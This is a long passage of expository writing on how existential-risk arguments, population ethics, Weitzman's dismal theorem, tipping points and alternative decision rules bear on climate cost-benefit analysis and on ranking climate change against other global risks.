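Programme B lowers the risk by a fixed amount. If a programme instead removes a fixed share of this century's risk, the starting level makes no difference in Thorstad's model. Halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, because the larger cut protects a proportionally shorter future. Each is worth half a century of human life, and removing this century's risk completely is worth one century. That is still billions of lives, but far less than the astronomical value some writers claim.

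Future centuries might be more valuable than this one because more people live in them or people live better. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, the twentieth twenty times, and so on, B is worth about 908,000 lives at a 10% risk and about 99 million at a 1% risk. Growth in value therefore strengthens the case for B, and does so much more if later risk is low.

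Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects to Bostrom's sum on related grounds. Bostrom applies his millionth of a percentage point to the chance of surviving for a billion years, which makes it harder to achieve than it sounds. For that chance to reach even a millionth of a percentage point, extinction risk must be no higher than about two in a million per century. Many writers who stress existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, and nobody alive today has much control over the risk a thousand centuries from now.

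His point about background risk applies to climate policy. A programme that prevents extinction from warming still leaves people exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. If Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 held in every later century, B would be worth only 58,000 lives. Thorstad's example is a $250 billion biosecurity effort, which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated would cost between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved in the most favourable of their three models. Once Thorstad includes a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, which he compares with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

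Population could also shrink without any catastrophe. Thorstad notes that standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below a billion. If there were a billion births a century instead of 10 billion, and the risk were 10%, B would be worth 17,000 lives.

### If the danger passes

Many pessimists, including Ord, think the present danger is temporary. They believe humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and traces it to the astronomer Carl Sagan.

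A later drop in risk can make B far more valuable, but the drop has to be very large. If the risk stays at 10% for five more centuries and then falls to 0.01%, B is worth about 59 million lives. If it falls only to 1%, B is worth about 630,000.

Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that B can be the better choice even if the hypothesis is unlikely. If there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% after five centuries, and a 99% chance that it will stay at 10%, B is worth about 690,000 lives, nearly seven times as much as A. A is the better choice only if the chance of the risk falling is below about 1 in 30,000.

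That threshold is so low partly because A and B were nearly equal to begin with. If A saved a million lives, B would need a 1.5% chance of a safe future to match it. Still, Thorstad's argument gives weaker support for choosing A than for doubting the confident claim that B is a thousand times better. It also makes the decision depend on whether humanity will become very safe in later centuries, a question climate science can do little to answer.

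### Who counts

B's larger values all assume a total view, on which an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, whether the extra comes from helping people or creating more of them. Many people reject this view. Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, and Beard tells Hear This Idea that the known ways of doing so are "all terrible" because every one has bad implications.

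The total view leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. However well a population lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt a method that lets 10^14 possible people outweigh 100,000 actual ones.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who never exist are not worse off, so B is worth 8,000 lives and A is clearly the better choice. But this reasoning also removes much of the objection to ordinary climate harms in the distant future. Energy policy affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive under a high-emissions policy would have existed under a low-emissions one. If their lives are worth living, the policy wasn't worse for them, even if their homes flooded because of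 it. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Someone who dismisses B on person-affecting grounds needs another reason to care about floods in 2200.

Others care about the average quality of life across everyone who ever lives. On this view, future lives add value only if they are better than the average so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 100 billion people born so far score 5 on average and that future lives would score 8. Another 90 billion lives would raise the overall average to about 6.4, and another 10^14 would raise it to almost 8. The second future is more than a thousand times larger but raises the average only about twice as much, so B's value depends far less on how long humanity lasts. If future lives would score 5, they add nothing, however many there are. The average view has absurd implications too. If the only person alive were in agony, adding a billion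 people in slightly milder agony would count as an improvement.

Some people give priority to the worst off, counting a benefit for more when it goes to someone badly off. If A mainly helps poor people, and future people will be richer, this favours A. If each life A saves counts double, A's value rises to 200,000, well above B's 98,000. But with 10^14 future lives, each life saved by A would have to count a thousand times as much as a future life for A to match B. Giving priority to the worst off could instead favour B if warming leaves later generations poorer than people today.

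All these calculations assume that future lives would be good on the whole. If they would contain more suffering than happiness, a total view would count it as better that they never exist. Hear This Idea cites the past century's falls in child mortality and child labour as reasons for optimism, though a trend over one century is weak evidence about the next thousand centuries.

### What population ethics does to a climate target

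In *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (2017), Méjean, Pottier and colleagues tested whether such disagreements change climate policy. They used an economic model to compare three policies: continuing past emission trends, limiting warming to 3 °C, and limiting it to 2 °C. Cutting emissions reduces consumption at first, but it limits later damage and may help humanity survive longer.

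The model has a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% a century. Above 1 °C of warming, each degree adds to the yearly risk. Nobody knows how much, so Méjean and colleagues tried values from zero to 1 in 100. They also varied the weight on population size from 0 (the average view) to 1 (the total view), a way of combining the two views that Ng proposed in 1989. Finally, they varied inequality aversion, which is how much more an extra bit of consumption counts for a poor person than for a rich one.

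The table gives some of their results for a fairly high inequality aversion of 2.5. The first column shows their yearly figures converted to added risk per century at 3 °C of warming.

| Added extinction risk per century at 3 °C | Average view | Population weight of 0.1 | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 °C | 3 °C | 3 °C |
| About 1 in 5,000 | 3 °C | 3 °C | 2 °C |
| About 1 in 500 | 3 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |
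| About 1 in 50 | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |

Even a little weight on population size therefore favours the stricter target if warming adds about 1 in 500 to the risk of extinction. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000, which covers all kinds of existential catastrophe together, falls between the two middle rows, where the choice of target still depends on the ethical view. Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 is lower than any non-zero risk that Méjean and colleagues tried.

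The total view supports 2 °C in this model even though the background risk is about as high as in the third version of Programme B. This is largely because less warming lowers the risk in every later century, while B lowers it only once. With 10 billion births and a 10% risk per century, a single cut of 1 in 10,000 is worth about 10 million lives, but the same cut in every century is worth about 100 million. Thorstad doubts that people today can do much about risks in the distant future. Carbon dioxide is a partial exception because it keeps the planet warmer for many centuries, though later generations might adapt or remove the carbon, which would end the benefit sooner.

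High inequality aversion usually favours weaker climate policy, because future people are much richer in the model. On the average view, with an inequality aversion of 3 or more and an added risk of 1 in 5,000 or less, the preferred policy is to make no emissions cuts. But with a population weight of 0.1 and a slightly higher added risk, raising inequality aversion shifts the preferred policy from 2 °C to 3 °C and then back to 2 °C. This happens because greater aversion reduces the measured value of rich future lives and the measured loss from giving up consumption at different rates.

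The added risks in this study are assumptions, so it can't show that 2 °C is the right target. Méjean and colleagues also treat extinction as all or nothing, which leaves out disasters that kill billions but not everyone. Their results are most useful for finding when a dispute about population ethics affects the choice of target. If warming adds 1 in 50 to the risk of extinction, supporters of the total and average views can agree on 2 °C without settling that dispute.

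### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If 10^14 future lives are at stake, a programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth as much as Programme A, though nobody could ever tell whether it had worked. If humanity might settle other planets and reach 10^30 lives, a reduction of 1 in 10^25 would be worth the same. The largest assumed future population would then determine every budget, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

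Space settlement can enter a calculation unnoticed. The philosopher Nick Beckstead assumed a 1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years and, if it does, a 1% chance that it survives for 100 trillion. That gives an expected future of 10 billion years. Nearly all of this comes from the 100-trillion-year scenario, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and in which people have presumably settled space. Without that scenario, the expected future is about a thousand times shorter.

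One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, which makes more sense for the combined effect of a policy than for each of its parts. Ten thousand programmes like B could together cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, but a government that dismissed each of them as negligible would fund none.

Another response is to put a ceiling on how good an outcome can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on the website of the research organisation Forethought, describes a future in which 100 billion people live happily in freedom and peace. Few people would give up the certainty of that future for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If value has a ceiling, some chances are too small to justify a given sacrifice, however good the possible outcome. But the value of saving a life today would then depend on how many happy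 people lived in ancient Egypt or live on other planets, because their lives would already count towards the ceiling.

Fanaticism is a serious objection to the version of B worth 100 million lives, but a much weaker one to the version worth 98,000, in which humanity is expected to last only about nine more centuries. If a climate programme still looks good on that assumption, the case for it doesn't depend on enormous numbers. The chance of catastrophe isn't necessarily tiny either, and people routinely insure against risks of 1 in 1,000.

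### Effects nobody can predict

Programme A also has long-run effects. The people it saves will have children, vote, invent things and burn fuel, and any of this could make extinction slightly more or less likely. If A changes the chance of extinction by one in ten million, and 10^14 future lives are at stake, the expected effect is 10 million lives gained or lost. The 100,000 lives that A certainly saves would then hardly matter, even in judging A. An official who counts future lives when judging B has to count them when judging A as well, and has no idea whether A's long-run effects make it better or worse.

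The usual reply is that unknown effects cancel out because they are as likely to be good as bad. This is reasonable when there is no evidence either way, for example about whether one of the people saved will have a grandchild who starts a war. It is less convincing when there are reasons to expect both good and bad effects, because nobody knows that these balance exactly. Saving lives in a poor country, for instance, may help it grow richer, which would make it better able to cope with disasters but might also increase its emissions.

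Extinction is permanent, so its duration is easier to predict than that of most other outcomes. If the effects of everything else people do fade over the centuries, someone who cares about the distant future has a reason to concentrate on survival. But this argument assumes that people can tell which programmes make survival more likely. B's one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk is an estimate, and a programme meant to prevent catastrophic warming might raise the risk by provoking a conflict. If there is a 40% chance that B raises the risk by one in a million instead of lowering it by that amount, its expected value falls by 80%.

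Like fanaticism, this problem is smaller if the future is shorter. With 98 billion lives at stake, a change in probability of one in ten million is worth only 9,800 lives in expectation, and A's value again depends on its certain benefit.

### Counting only the living

Governments may not need to settle any of this to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports this spending, even if future generations count for nothing.

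In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider a set of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They estimate that these measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Given a world population below 9 billion, that would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is about $1.27 trillion. Discounting future benefits heavily, which means giving them much less weight, reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

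The weakest part of this argument is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement. The measures would still break even at about 0.06, but not at 0.01. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is a better estimate.

Their method shows that Programme B may be worth funding as well as Programme A, though it doesn't favour B over A, since B saves only 8,000 of the people now alive. B saves an expected 330 American lives, worth about $2.3 billion at $7 million each, before discounting. If B costs the United States less than that, it passes the test, and the government can fund it without taking a view on population ethics.

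Shulman and Thornley also give a political reason to leave future generations out of the main case. If the loss of those generations outweighs almost everything else, governments should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in extinction risk, and voters would not accept that. The two also expect the extra spending to achieve little, because governments would already have funded the best measures, leaving less risk for later ones to remove. Suppose a pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of ending civilisation if it does, for an overall risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point. Halving the other after that lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

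Shulman and Thornley would let policy reflect people's concern for later generations, measured by what they are willing to pay. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could shelter and later rebuild. They also note that replacing fossil fuels may cost any one country more than it would gain, but still be worthwhile for a group of countries that agree to act together.

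### Is survival the right target?

People who share Bostrom's concern for the distant future have also criticised his rule. In August 2025 MacAskill published *Better Futures*, a series of essays arguing that improving the future can matter as much as making sure there is one. *Beyond Existential Risk* applies this idea to Bostrom's rule. Its main example is a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make civilisation permanently 5% worse, by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If survival without that government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, rejecting the government has an expected value of 99, while accepting it gives a certain 95. Bostrom's rule favours the world government even though it is the worse option.

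The rule works well if nearly every possible future is either excellent or almost worthless, because then only the chance of reaching an excellent one matters. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this is unlikely. Different groups could control different parts of the future and use them well or badly, so the future's total value could fall anywhere in between. Decisions made this century could also fix some of those differences permanently, mainly through advanced AI and the settlement of space.

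Maxipok is Bostrom's short name for his rule. A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* replied that most permanent changes of this kind would leave a future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, so they would count as existential catastrophes and the rule would cover them. But this reply doesn't apply to the world government, which leaves 95% of the future's value intact.

Climate change causes many losses that are permanent but not existential. If the Maldives become uninhabitable or a coral species dies out, every later generation inherits a slightly poorer world. Bostrom's rule gives such losses no weight unless they also change the chance of an existential catastrophe. Someone who maximises expected value has to count them, and their total grows the longer humanity survives.

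## Carrying catastrophe into cost-benefit analysis

Governments that weigh climate policies in money need a price for carbon dioxide. They usually use the social cost of carbon, which is the money value of the harm from emitting one more tonne. In 2023, under the Biden administration, the US Environmental Protection Agency put it at about $190. A measure that costs $150 for every tonne it avoids is worth funding at that price, but not at a price of $100.

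### How a standard appraisal prices a tonne

Economists calculate the social cost of carbon with integrated assessment models, computer programs that combine simple models of the economy and the climate. They run a model once with an expected path of emissions, then again with slightly more carbon dioxide emitted in one year. In each run, emissions raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which raises the temperature, and the warming reduces economic output. Dividing the extra loss in the second run by the number of extra tonnes gives the harm from one tonne, which is spread over several centuries.

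They then discount the later losses, usually at a rate with two parts:

discount rate = pure time preference + η × growth in consumption

One part of the discount rate, pure time preference, gives welfare less weight simply because it comes later. The other part reflects how much less an extra dollar matters to richer people, which η (eta) measures. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the income. In most of these models, η also measures aversion to risk. With no pure time preference, an η of 2 and 2% growth, the discount rate is 4%, and $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $20 today. At a rate of 1.4%, it counts as about $250.

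The damage function, the formula that turns temperature into lost output, can make catastrophic warming look minor. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, examines the formula from a 2008 version of DICE, a widely used model by the economist William Nordhaus. In that formula, 4 °C of warming reduces output by 4%, and 10 °C reduces it by 19%. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries and then loses 19%, people end up 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times, as if growth had been 1.9% a year. Weitzman contrasts this with evidence that slightly more warming would expose more than half of today's population to lethal heat, and adds that Nordhaus never meant the formula for such temperatures. A book review on the Independent Institute's website quotes a harsher view from the economist Robert Pindyck, that damage functions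 have no basis in theory or evidence.

Averaging can understate how much a catastrophic outcome matters, even when the damage estimates are right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that climate change has a 95% chance of reducing consumption by 3% and a 5% chance of reducing it by 60%. A model that runs only the most likely case gives a loss of 3%, and the average loss is 5.9%. But losing a dollar hurts more when people have already lost most of what they had. With an η of 2, the gamble is as bad as a certain loss of 9.5%.

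Weitzman (2009), in *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change*, observes that most models either treat central forecasts as certain or cut off the tail of extreme outcomes. The resulting advice is typically a "policy ramp", in which emission controls start gently and tighten over decades while carbon dioxide climbs to 650–700 ppm. He argues that other equally reasonable assumptions about the tail, the damage and the discount rate lead to quite different advice.

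### Extinction in the discount rate

The *Stern Review*, a 2006 study of climate economics for the British government, included the risk of extinction in its discount rate. It argued against caring less about people merely because they live later. But a benefit in 2126 is worth nothing if nobody is alive to enjoy it, so the review assumed a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would not survive and used that as its rate of pure time preference.

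With a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or 90.5%, so even this small annual risk adds up to a 9.5% chance of extinction. The 0.1% rate is assumed rather than estimated. Discounting at this rate still gives the future far more weight than many economists do. Welfare a century from now counts for 90.5% of welfare today, compared with 23% if pure time preference is 1.5% a year.

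Used this way, a higher extinction risk weakens the case for cutting emissions. Ord's estimate of total existential risk, 1 in 6 a century, is equivalent to about 0.18% a year. If all of that were extinction, welfare two centuries from now would count for 69% instead of 82%. The same effect makes a dangerous future less valuable in Thorstad's model.

The method also assumes that policy cannot change the risk of extinction. If warming adds to that risk, cutting emissions makes it more likely that anyone will be alive to benefit, and an appraisal has to count that effect separately. Méjean and colleagues do this by making the yearly risk rise with temperature.

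Discounting for extinction also leaves out any aversion to gambling with the whole future. Without time preference, a standard appraisal gives the same value to 1,000 more good years for certain as to an even chance of 2,000 or none. *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2013) compares the standard measure with one that penalises such gambles, using a model in which pollution affects the risk of collapse.

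### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that unlikely but catastrophic outcomes could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, including the discount rate. He asked how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit for people about two centuries from now.

Set today's consumption at 1 and let C be future consumption after climate damage. An extra unit is worth C^(−η) to people who have C, so it is worth most when they have least. Averaging over every possible future gives:

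value today of a sure future unit = β × E[C^(−η)] = β × E[exp(−ηY)]

Here β is the time discount factor, E means the probability-weighted average, and Y = ln C is the growth of log consumption between now and then.

If Y follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a known mean μ and a known spread s, the value is finite:

value = β × exp(−ημ + ½η²s²)

If β = 1, η = 2 and μ = 1, the future is typically 2.7 times richer than today. The extra unit is then worth 0.22 units today if the spread is 0.5, 1 unit if it is 1, and 403 units if it is 2. Someone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the spread is 2 must therefore value the extra unit at more than 4 units today.

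In reality nobody knows the spread. Weitzman supposes that people start with a broad belief, in which the probability of a spread s is proportional to s^(−k), and then learn from n observations. When they average over all possible spreads, their distribution for Y has fatter tails than a normal distribution, and the probability of a very low value y shrinks only in proportion to |y|^−(n+k).

The value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially as y falls. Suppose n + k is 20 and η is 2, and let x be the drop in log consumption. Far out in the tail, the contribution to the average is roughly proportional to e^(2x) ÷ x^20. It shrinks until x reaches 10 and then grows without limit, so the average is infinite. More evidence increases n and moves the turning point further out, but no finite amount removes it. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

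The turning point in this example comes when consumption falls to about 1/22,000 of today's level. Nobody could survive on that, so the infinity comes entirely from futures in which everyone has already died. The finite numbers that result from ruling out such futures are more useful to a decision-maker.

### The floor decides the answer

Weitzman himself ruled them out by putting a floor under consumption. He based it on the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from how much people pay to reduce small risks of death. If people value a life at L times their yearly consumption and η is 2, the floor in his model is 1 ÷ (1 + L) of today's consumption. Studies of individuals suggest an L of about 100, which gives a floor of about 1%. Weitzman thinks L should be much higher for the end of civilisation, but nobody knows how much higher. An L of 1,000 gives a floor of about 0.1%.

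Under his formula, a society facing a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to avoid it if L is 1,000. The share is 33% if L is 100 and 98% if L is 10,000.

An example with only two possible futures shows the same dependence without fat tails. Normal consumption is 100, η is 2, and there is a 1% chance that consumption collapses to 10, 1 or 0.1, depending on the case. With η at 2, the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, so a unit after a collapse to 10 is worth 100 times as much as in normal times. Weighted by its 1% probability, the collapse adds as much to the average value of an extra unit as one certain unit in normal times.

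| Consumption after the collapse | Weight of one extra unit | Weight of a 1% rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 |

Both columns show the catastrophe's weight after allowing for its 1% chance, relative to a weight of 1 for the same benefit received with certainty in normal times. The last column is closer to the effect of emission cuts, which in these models usually reduce the share of output that warming destroys. Preventing the loss of a given share saves less when output is lower. Weitzman (2013) calculates the benefit this way in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*. This method gives much lower weights, but each tenfold drop in the floor still multiplies the catastrophe's weight by ten.

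If normal consumption is $10,000 a person each year, the three collapses leave $1,000, $100 and $10. People have lived on $1,000 a year, but $10 would mean mass death. Society would then have to decide how much to pay to prevent those deaths, and it can't work that out from the value of an extra dollar to a survivor.

### Objections and replies

Nordhaus found the theorem's implications unbelievable. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. With the kind of utility function Weitzman used, zero consumption is infinitely bad, so they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20.

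Weitzman agreed that the infinite result is "absurd" and cannot describe what society would pay to avoid one tonne of emissions. But in his 2011 reply to critics he called the infinity a side show. Economists can remove it by setting a limit in their models on temperature, consumption or how bad ruin can be, and he thought the recommended policy might then depend on a limit that nobody can justify.

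*Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of the debate by Conte and Kelly (2021), reports that models differ in how much the amount worth spending depends on the cap on the worst case. In one study, raising the maximum possible warming from 20 °C to 50 °C left the amount worth paying to eliminate all climate damage at 3–5% of consumption, but that study assumed that 11 °C of warming costs only 20% of output. In another, a floor on consumption at 0.5% of today's level justified spending 10% of consumption, and a floor at a ten-millionth of today's level justified spending 99%.

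Conte and Kelly add that this range may matter less than it seems, because a later version of DICE put the cost of eliminating carbon emissions at about 7.4% of world output. If society should be willing to pay 10%, that is already enough to justify ending emissions, and a willingness to pay 99% would hardly change the advice.

Pindyck pointed out in 2011 that a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one if there is a limit to how valuable an extra unit of consumption can be. Weitzman's figures help explain why. He fitted a thin and a fat tail to the same central estimates of climate sensitivity. At greenhouse gas levels equivalent to 800 ppm of carbon dioxide, the chance of passing 5 °C of warming is 42% with the thin tail and 38% with the fat tail. The chance of passing 10 °C is 0.64% with the thin tail and 4.8% with the fat tail. If most of the harm has already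 happened at 5 °C, the thin tail is more worrying.

Other critics accept that the first unit set aside for the future could be infinitely valuable but deny that society should therefore spend without limit. A starving person would give almost anything for a first loaf of bread, but not for a fiftieth. Similarly, once people have set aside a certain amount for the future, consumption can't fall below that amount, so adding more has only finite value. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that cutting emissions offers no such guarantee, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that catastrophe remains possible under a wide range of policies.

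Millner therefore built a version of the theorem with a policy in it, in which spending on emission cuts can thin the tail of the temperature distribution. Expected welfare in his model is finite only if:

temperature exponent > 1 + damage exponent × (η − 1)

The temperature exponent measures how quickly the probability of warming falls at extreme temperatures, and the damage exponent measures how steeply damage rises with temperature. If both are 2, η must be below 1.5 for the theorem not to apply. With a damage exponent of 6.7, which Weitzman once estimated, η must be below 1.15. Economists often use an η of 2, so the theorem can still hold with a policy in place, provided that temperature has no upper limit.

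Nordhaus doubts that the tails are so fat. He derived an upper limit on climate sensitivity of about 12 °C from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data. He also criticised Weitzman for averaging the top percentiles of 22 studies to get a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide eventually brings more than 10 °C. Averaging percentiles ignores that independent studies together narrow the uncertainty. This criticism is sound, and the IPCC's present range makes such values look far less likely. Weitzman replied that even if warming has an upper limit, the damage from 10 °C or more is so uncertain that the tail of *consumption* could still be fat.

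Nordhaus also looked at consumption, using output per person as a proxy, in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half within a decade in 1.1% of his observations, mostly because of wars and commodity prices. The tail was fat, but the average would become infinite only with an η of about 4 or more, which is higher than economists usually find. This is useful evidence about national disasters but weak evidence about a global one, since each of those countries could trade with others that were doing better.

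Millner concludes that only the objection to the utility function succeeds. If total ruin is extremely but not infinitely bad, the infinity disappears whatever the shape of the tail. Somebody still has to decide how bad ruin is for a whole society, and asking individuals doesn't settle it. Millner shows that society's total utility may lack a lower limit even if each person's utility has one, because the few most risk-averse people can dominate the total.

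Researchers also disagree about whether society could learn of a disaster in time. In one model that Conte and Kelly describe, observing temperatures for a few decades thins the tail enough that people can correct their policy later. Weitzman was less hopeful because carbon dioxide leaves the air so slowly. If its concentration peaked at 800 ppm and all emissions then stopped, about 650 ppm would remain after a century and 500 ppm after a thousand years.

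The theorem is a good reason to distrust an appraisal that cuts off the tail if nobody has checked how the cut affects the result. It doesn't prove that climate policy deserves unlimited money, and Weitzman didn't claim that it does. In his original paper, he took it to favour more caution about emissions but said he didn't know how much more. Nordhaus illustrates how to check a cutoff with the example of deciding how far from a geological fault people may build. Planners might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then include those with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%. If the safe distance settles at around 100 metres, they can ignore the rest of the tail. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the result depends on where they stopped. Economists can test the social cost of carbon in the same way.

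### What tipping points add

Several groups have put physical tipping points into the models. In 2021 Simon Dietz and colleagues combined published studies of eight, including thawing permafrost, melting ice sheets and the dieback of the Amazon. Together the eight tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with roughly a 10% chance of more than doubling it. A slowdown of the Atlantic circulation slightly lowered the cost, because it offsets some of the warming in countries around the North Atlantic.

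An increase of 25% seems small beside the warnings about tipping points, and this is partly due to the method. Dietz and colleagues translated the effects of most tipping points into extra warming or sea-level rise, and then into lost consumption. Their model doesn't include war or state failure, so it leaves out the cascades that worry Kemp and colleagues. Steve Keen, Timothy Lenton and colleagues objected in 2022 that the damage estimates could not be reconciled with the scientific literature.

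Different assumptions produce far larger effects. A 2016 study by Yongyang Cai, Lenton and Thomas Lontzek found that including five tipping points that could trigger one another raised the social cost of carbon from $15 to $116.

Newer estimates of the total are higher still, though tipping points are only part of the reason. Frances Moore and colleagues (2024) adjusted the published figures to match what surveyed experts thought models should include, and got an average of $283 for a tonne emitted in 2020. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig (2024) compared past swings in global temperature with economic output and got more than $1,000, without modelling tipping points. Economists' disagreement about the damage from ordinary warming therefore changes the price of a tonne more than the 25% added for tipping points does.

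### Several catastrophes at once

A cost-benefit analysis that handles unlikely but extreme climate outcomes perfectly could still mislead a government that also faces pandemics and nuclear war. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that averting each of several catastrophes can be worth more than it costs when considered on its own, even though averting all of them would be a mistake.

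In the simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless people prevent them. Preventing each one costs 35% of current and future consumption. With an η of 2, people would pay 40% to prevent one, so each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself. Welfare is −5 if they prevent neither, −4.62 if they prevent one and −4.73 if they prevent both, so they should prevent exactly one. After paying for the first project, they are poorer and the future is already safer, so they would pay only 33% to prevent the second catastrophe, which is less than it costs.

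Other dangers also increase the initial value of preventing each catastrophe. If there were only one catastrophe, preventing it would be worth 33% of consumption. The threat of a second raises this to 40%, because losing half of consumption hurts people more when the other catastrophe may already have halved it.

Ranking the projects and starting with the best doesn't always work either. In an example with three catastrophes, preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost and would be the right choice if people could prevent only one. But the best plan is to prevent only the other two.

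These results depend on the projects being very large. If preventing each of the two catastrophes cost 7.4% of consumption, the cost of an emission-free economy in DICE, preventing both would clearly be best. A government can appraise modest programmes separately, but if several would each take a large share of national income, it has to compare combinations of them.

### Other rules for deciding

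Because the expected value of a climate policy can depend so heavily on the floor, some people prefer other decision rules. This table uses invented policies to show how much the rules' results can differ.

| Policy | Normal consumption | Chance of catastrophe | Consumption in a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra cuts | 100 | 3% | 10 |
| Moderate emission cuts | 97 | 1.2% | 10 |
| Deep emission cuts | 90 | 0.8% | 10 |
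| Enormous food reserves | 70 | 3% | 15 |

Making no extra cuts gives the highest average consumption, at 97.3. Moderate cuts give the highest expected welfare if η is 2. A rule that the chance of catastrophe must stay below 1% allows only deep cuts. Someone who chooses by the worst case would build the food reserves, because the worst outcome is then 15 rather than 10.

The worst-case rule does badly here. Following it means giving up 30 units of consumption in 97% of futures to gain 5 in the other 3%, and the choice would be the same if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. The rule also can't rank the three policies whose worst case is 10, although that outcome is nearly four times as likely under one as under another. If every policy leaves some chance of extinction, it can't rank any of them. The rule makes more sense when the options cost about the same and nobody can say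 which disasters are more likely, as may be true of some forms of solar geoengineering.

A limit on the probability of ruin, like the one regulators set for insurers, at least takes probability into account. But it gives no credit for improvements that stop short of the limit or go beyond it. In the table, it requires giving up 7 more units of consumption to lower the risk from 1.2% to 0.8%. If moderate cuts had brought the risk to 0.99%, they would have met the limit, and the extra 7 units would not have been required. The limit also treats recoverable and unrecoverable ruin alike.

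The date to which the limit applies also matters. A 5% limit on the chance of 4 °C of warming would permit the Medium emissions scenario if it applied to 2100, but forbid it if it applied to 2150. Applying such a limit also requires knowing the probability of the worst outcomes, which Weitzman says nobody can learn from experience. The rule works best when the danger is well measured and officials need a clear line to enforce.

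People who describe mitigation as insurance are usually recommending something close to maximising expected welfare. Moderate emissions cuts lower average consumption from 97.3 to about 96, just as people who insure their houses pay more in premiums, on average, than they get back. The cuts are worthwhile because they help most in the futures where people have least. Weitzman compares someone who doubts the fat tail to an adviser who says fire insurance is unnecessary because few houses burn down. He argues that if the advice for and against insurance seems equally credible, the owner should lean towards buying it.

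Comparing emission cuts to insurance can mislead. An insurer pays for a burnt house with other customers' money, but nobody outside the Earth can compensate its inhabitants, so emission cuts are more like installing sprinklers. Warming may also be worst in futures where the economy has grown fastest and burned the most fuel. Cuts would then mostly protect people who are rich, whereas insurance helps people when they are poorer. Measures against warming can also carry dangerous tail risks, and Weitzman wants appraisals to include them, for example the chance that buried carbon dioxide escapes.

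Expected welfare is a poor guide when the result depends on an arbitrary consumption floor. Suppose the catastrophe in the table would leave 1 unit of consumption instead of 10, but the food reserves would still guarantee 15. With an η of 2, the reserves would then give the highest expected welfare, even if they reduced consumption by 30 units in normal times. An official who can't say whether the floor is 10 or 1 should calculate expected welfare with both and show the minister that the choice between moderate cuts and food reserves depends on which floor is used.

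## Ranking climate change against other global risks

A foundation with $10 million to give away doesn't need a price for carbon. It needs to know whether the money would do more good in climate change or in another field, such as preventing pandemics. Existential-risk funders and their advisers usually compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already receives relative to its size. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. With suitable definitions, the three multiply together:

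good done by one more dollar = good done by solving the whole problem × share of it solved by each 1% rise in spending × percentage rise in spending from one more dollar

The last term is larger for small fields, because an extra dollar is a hundred times larger as a share of $1 billion than of $100 billion. People also tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money usually buys less.

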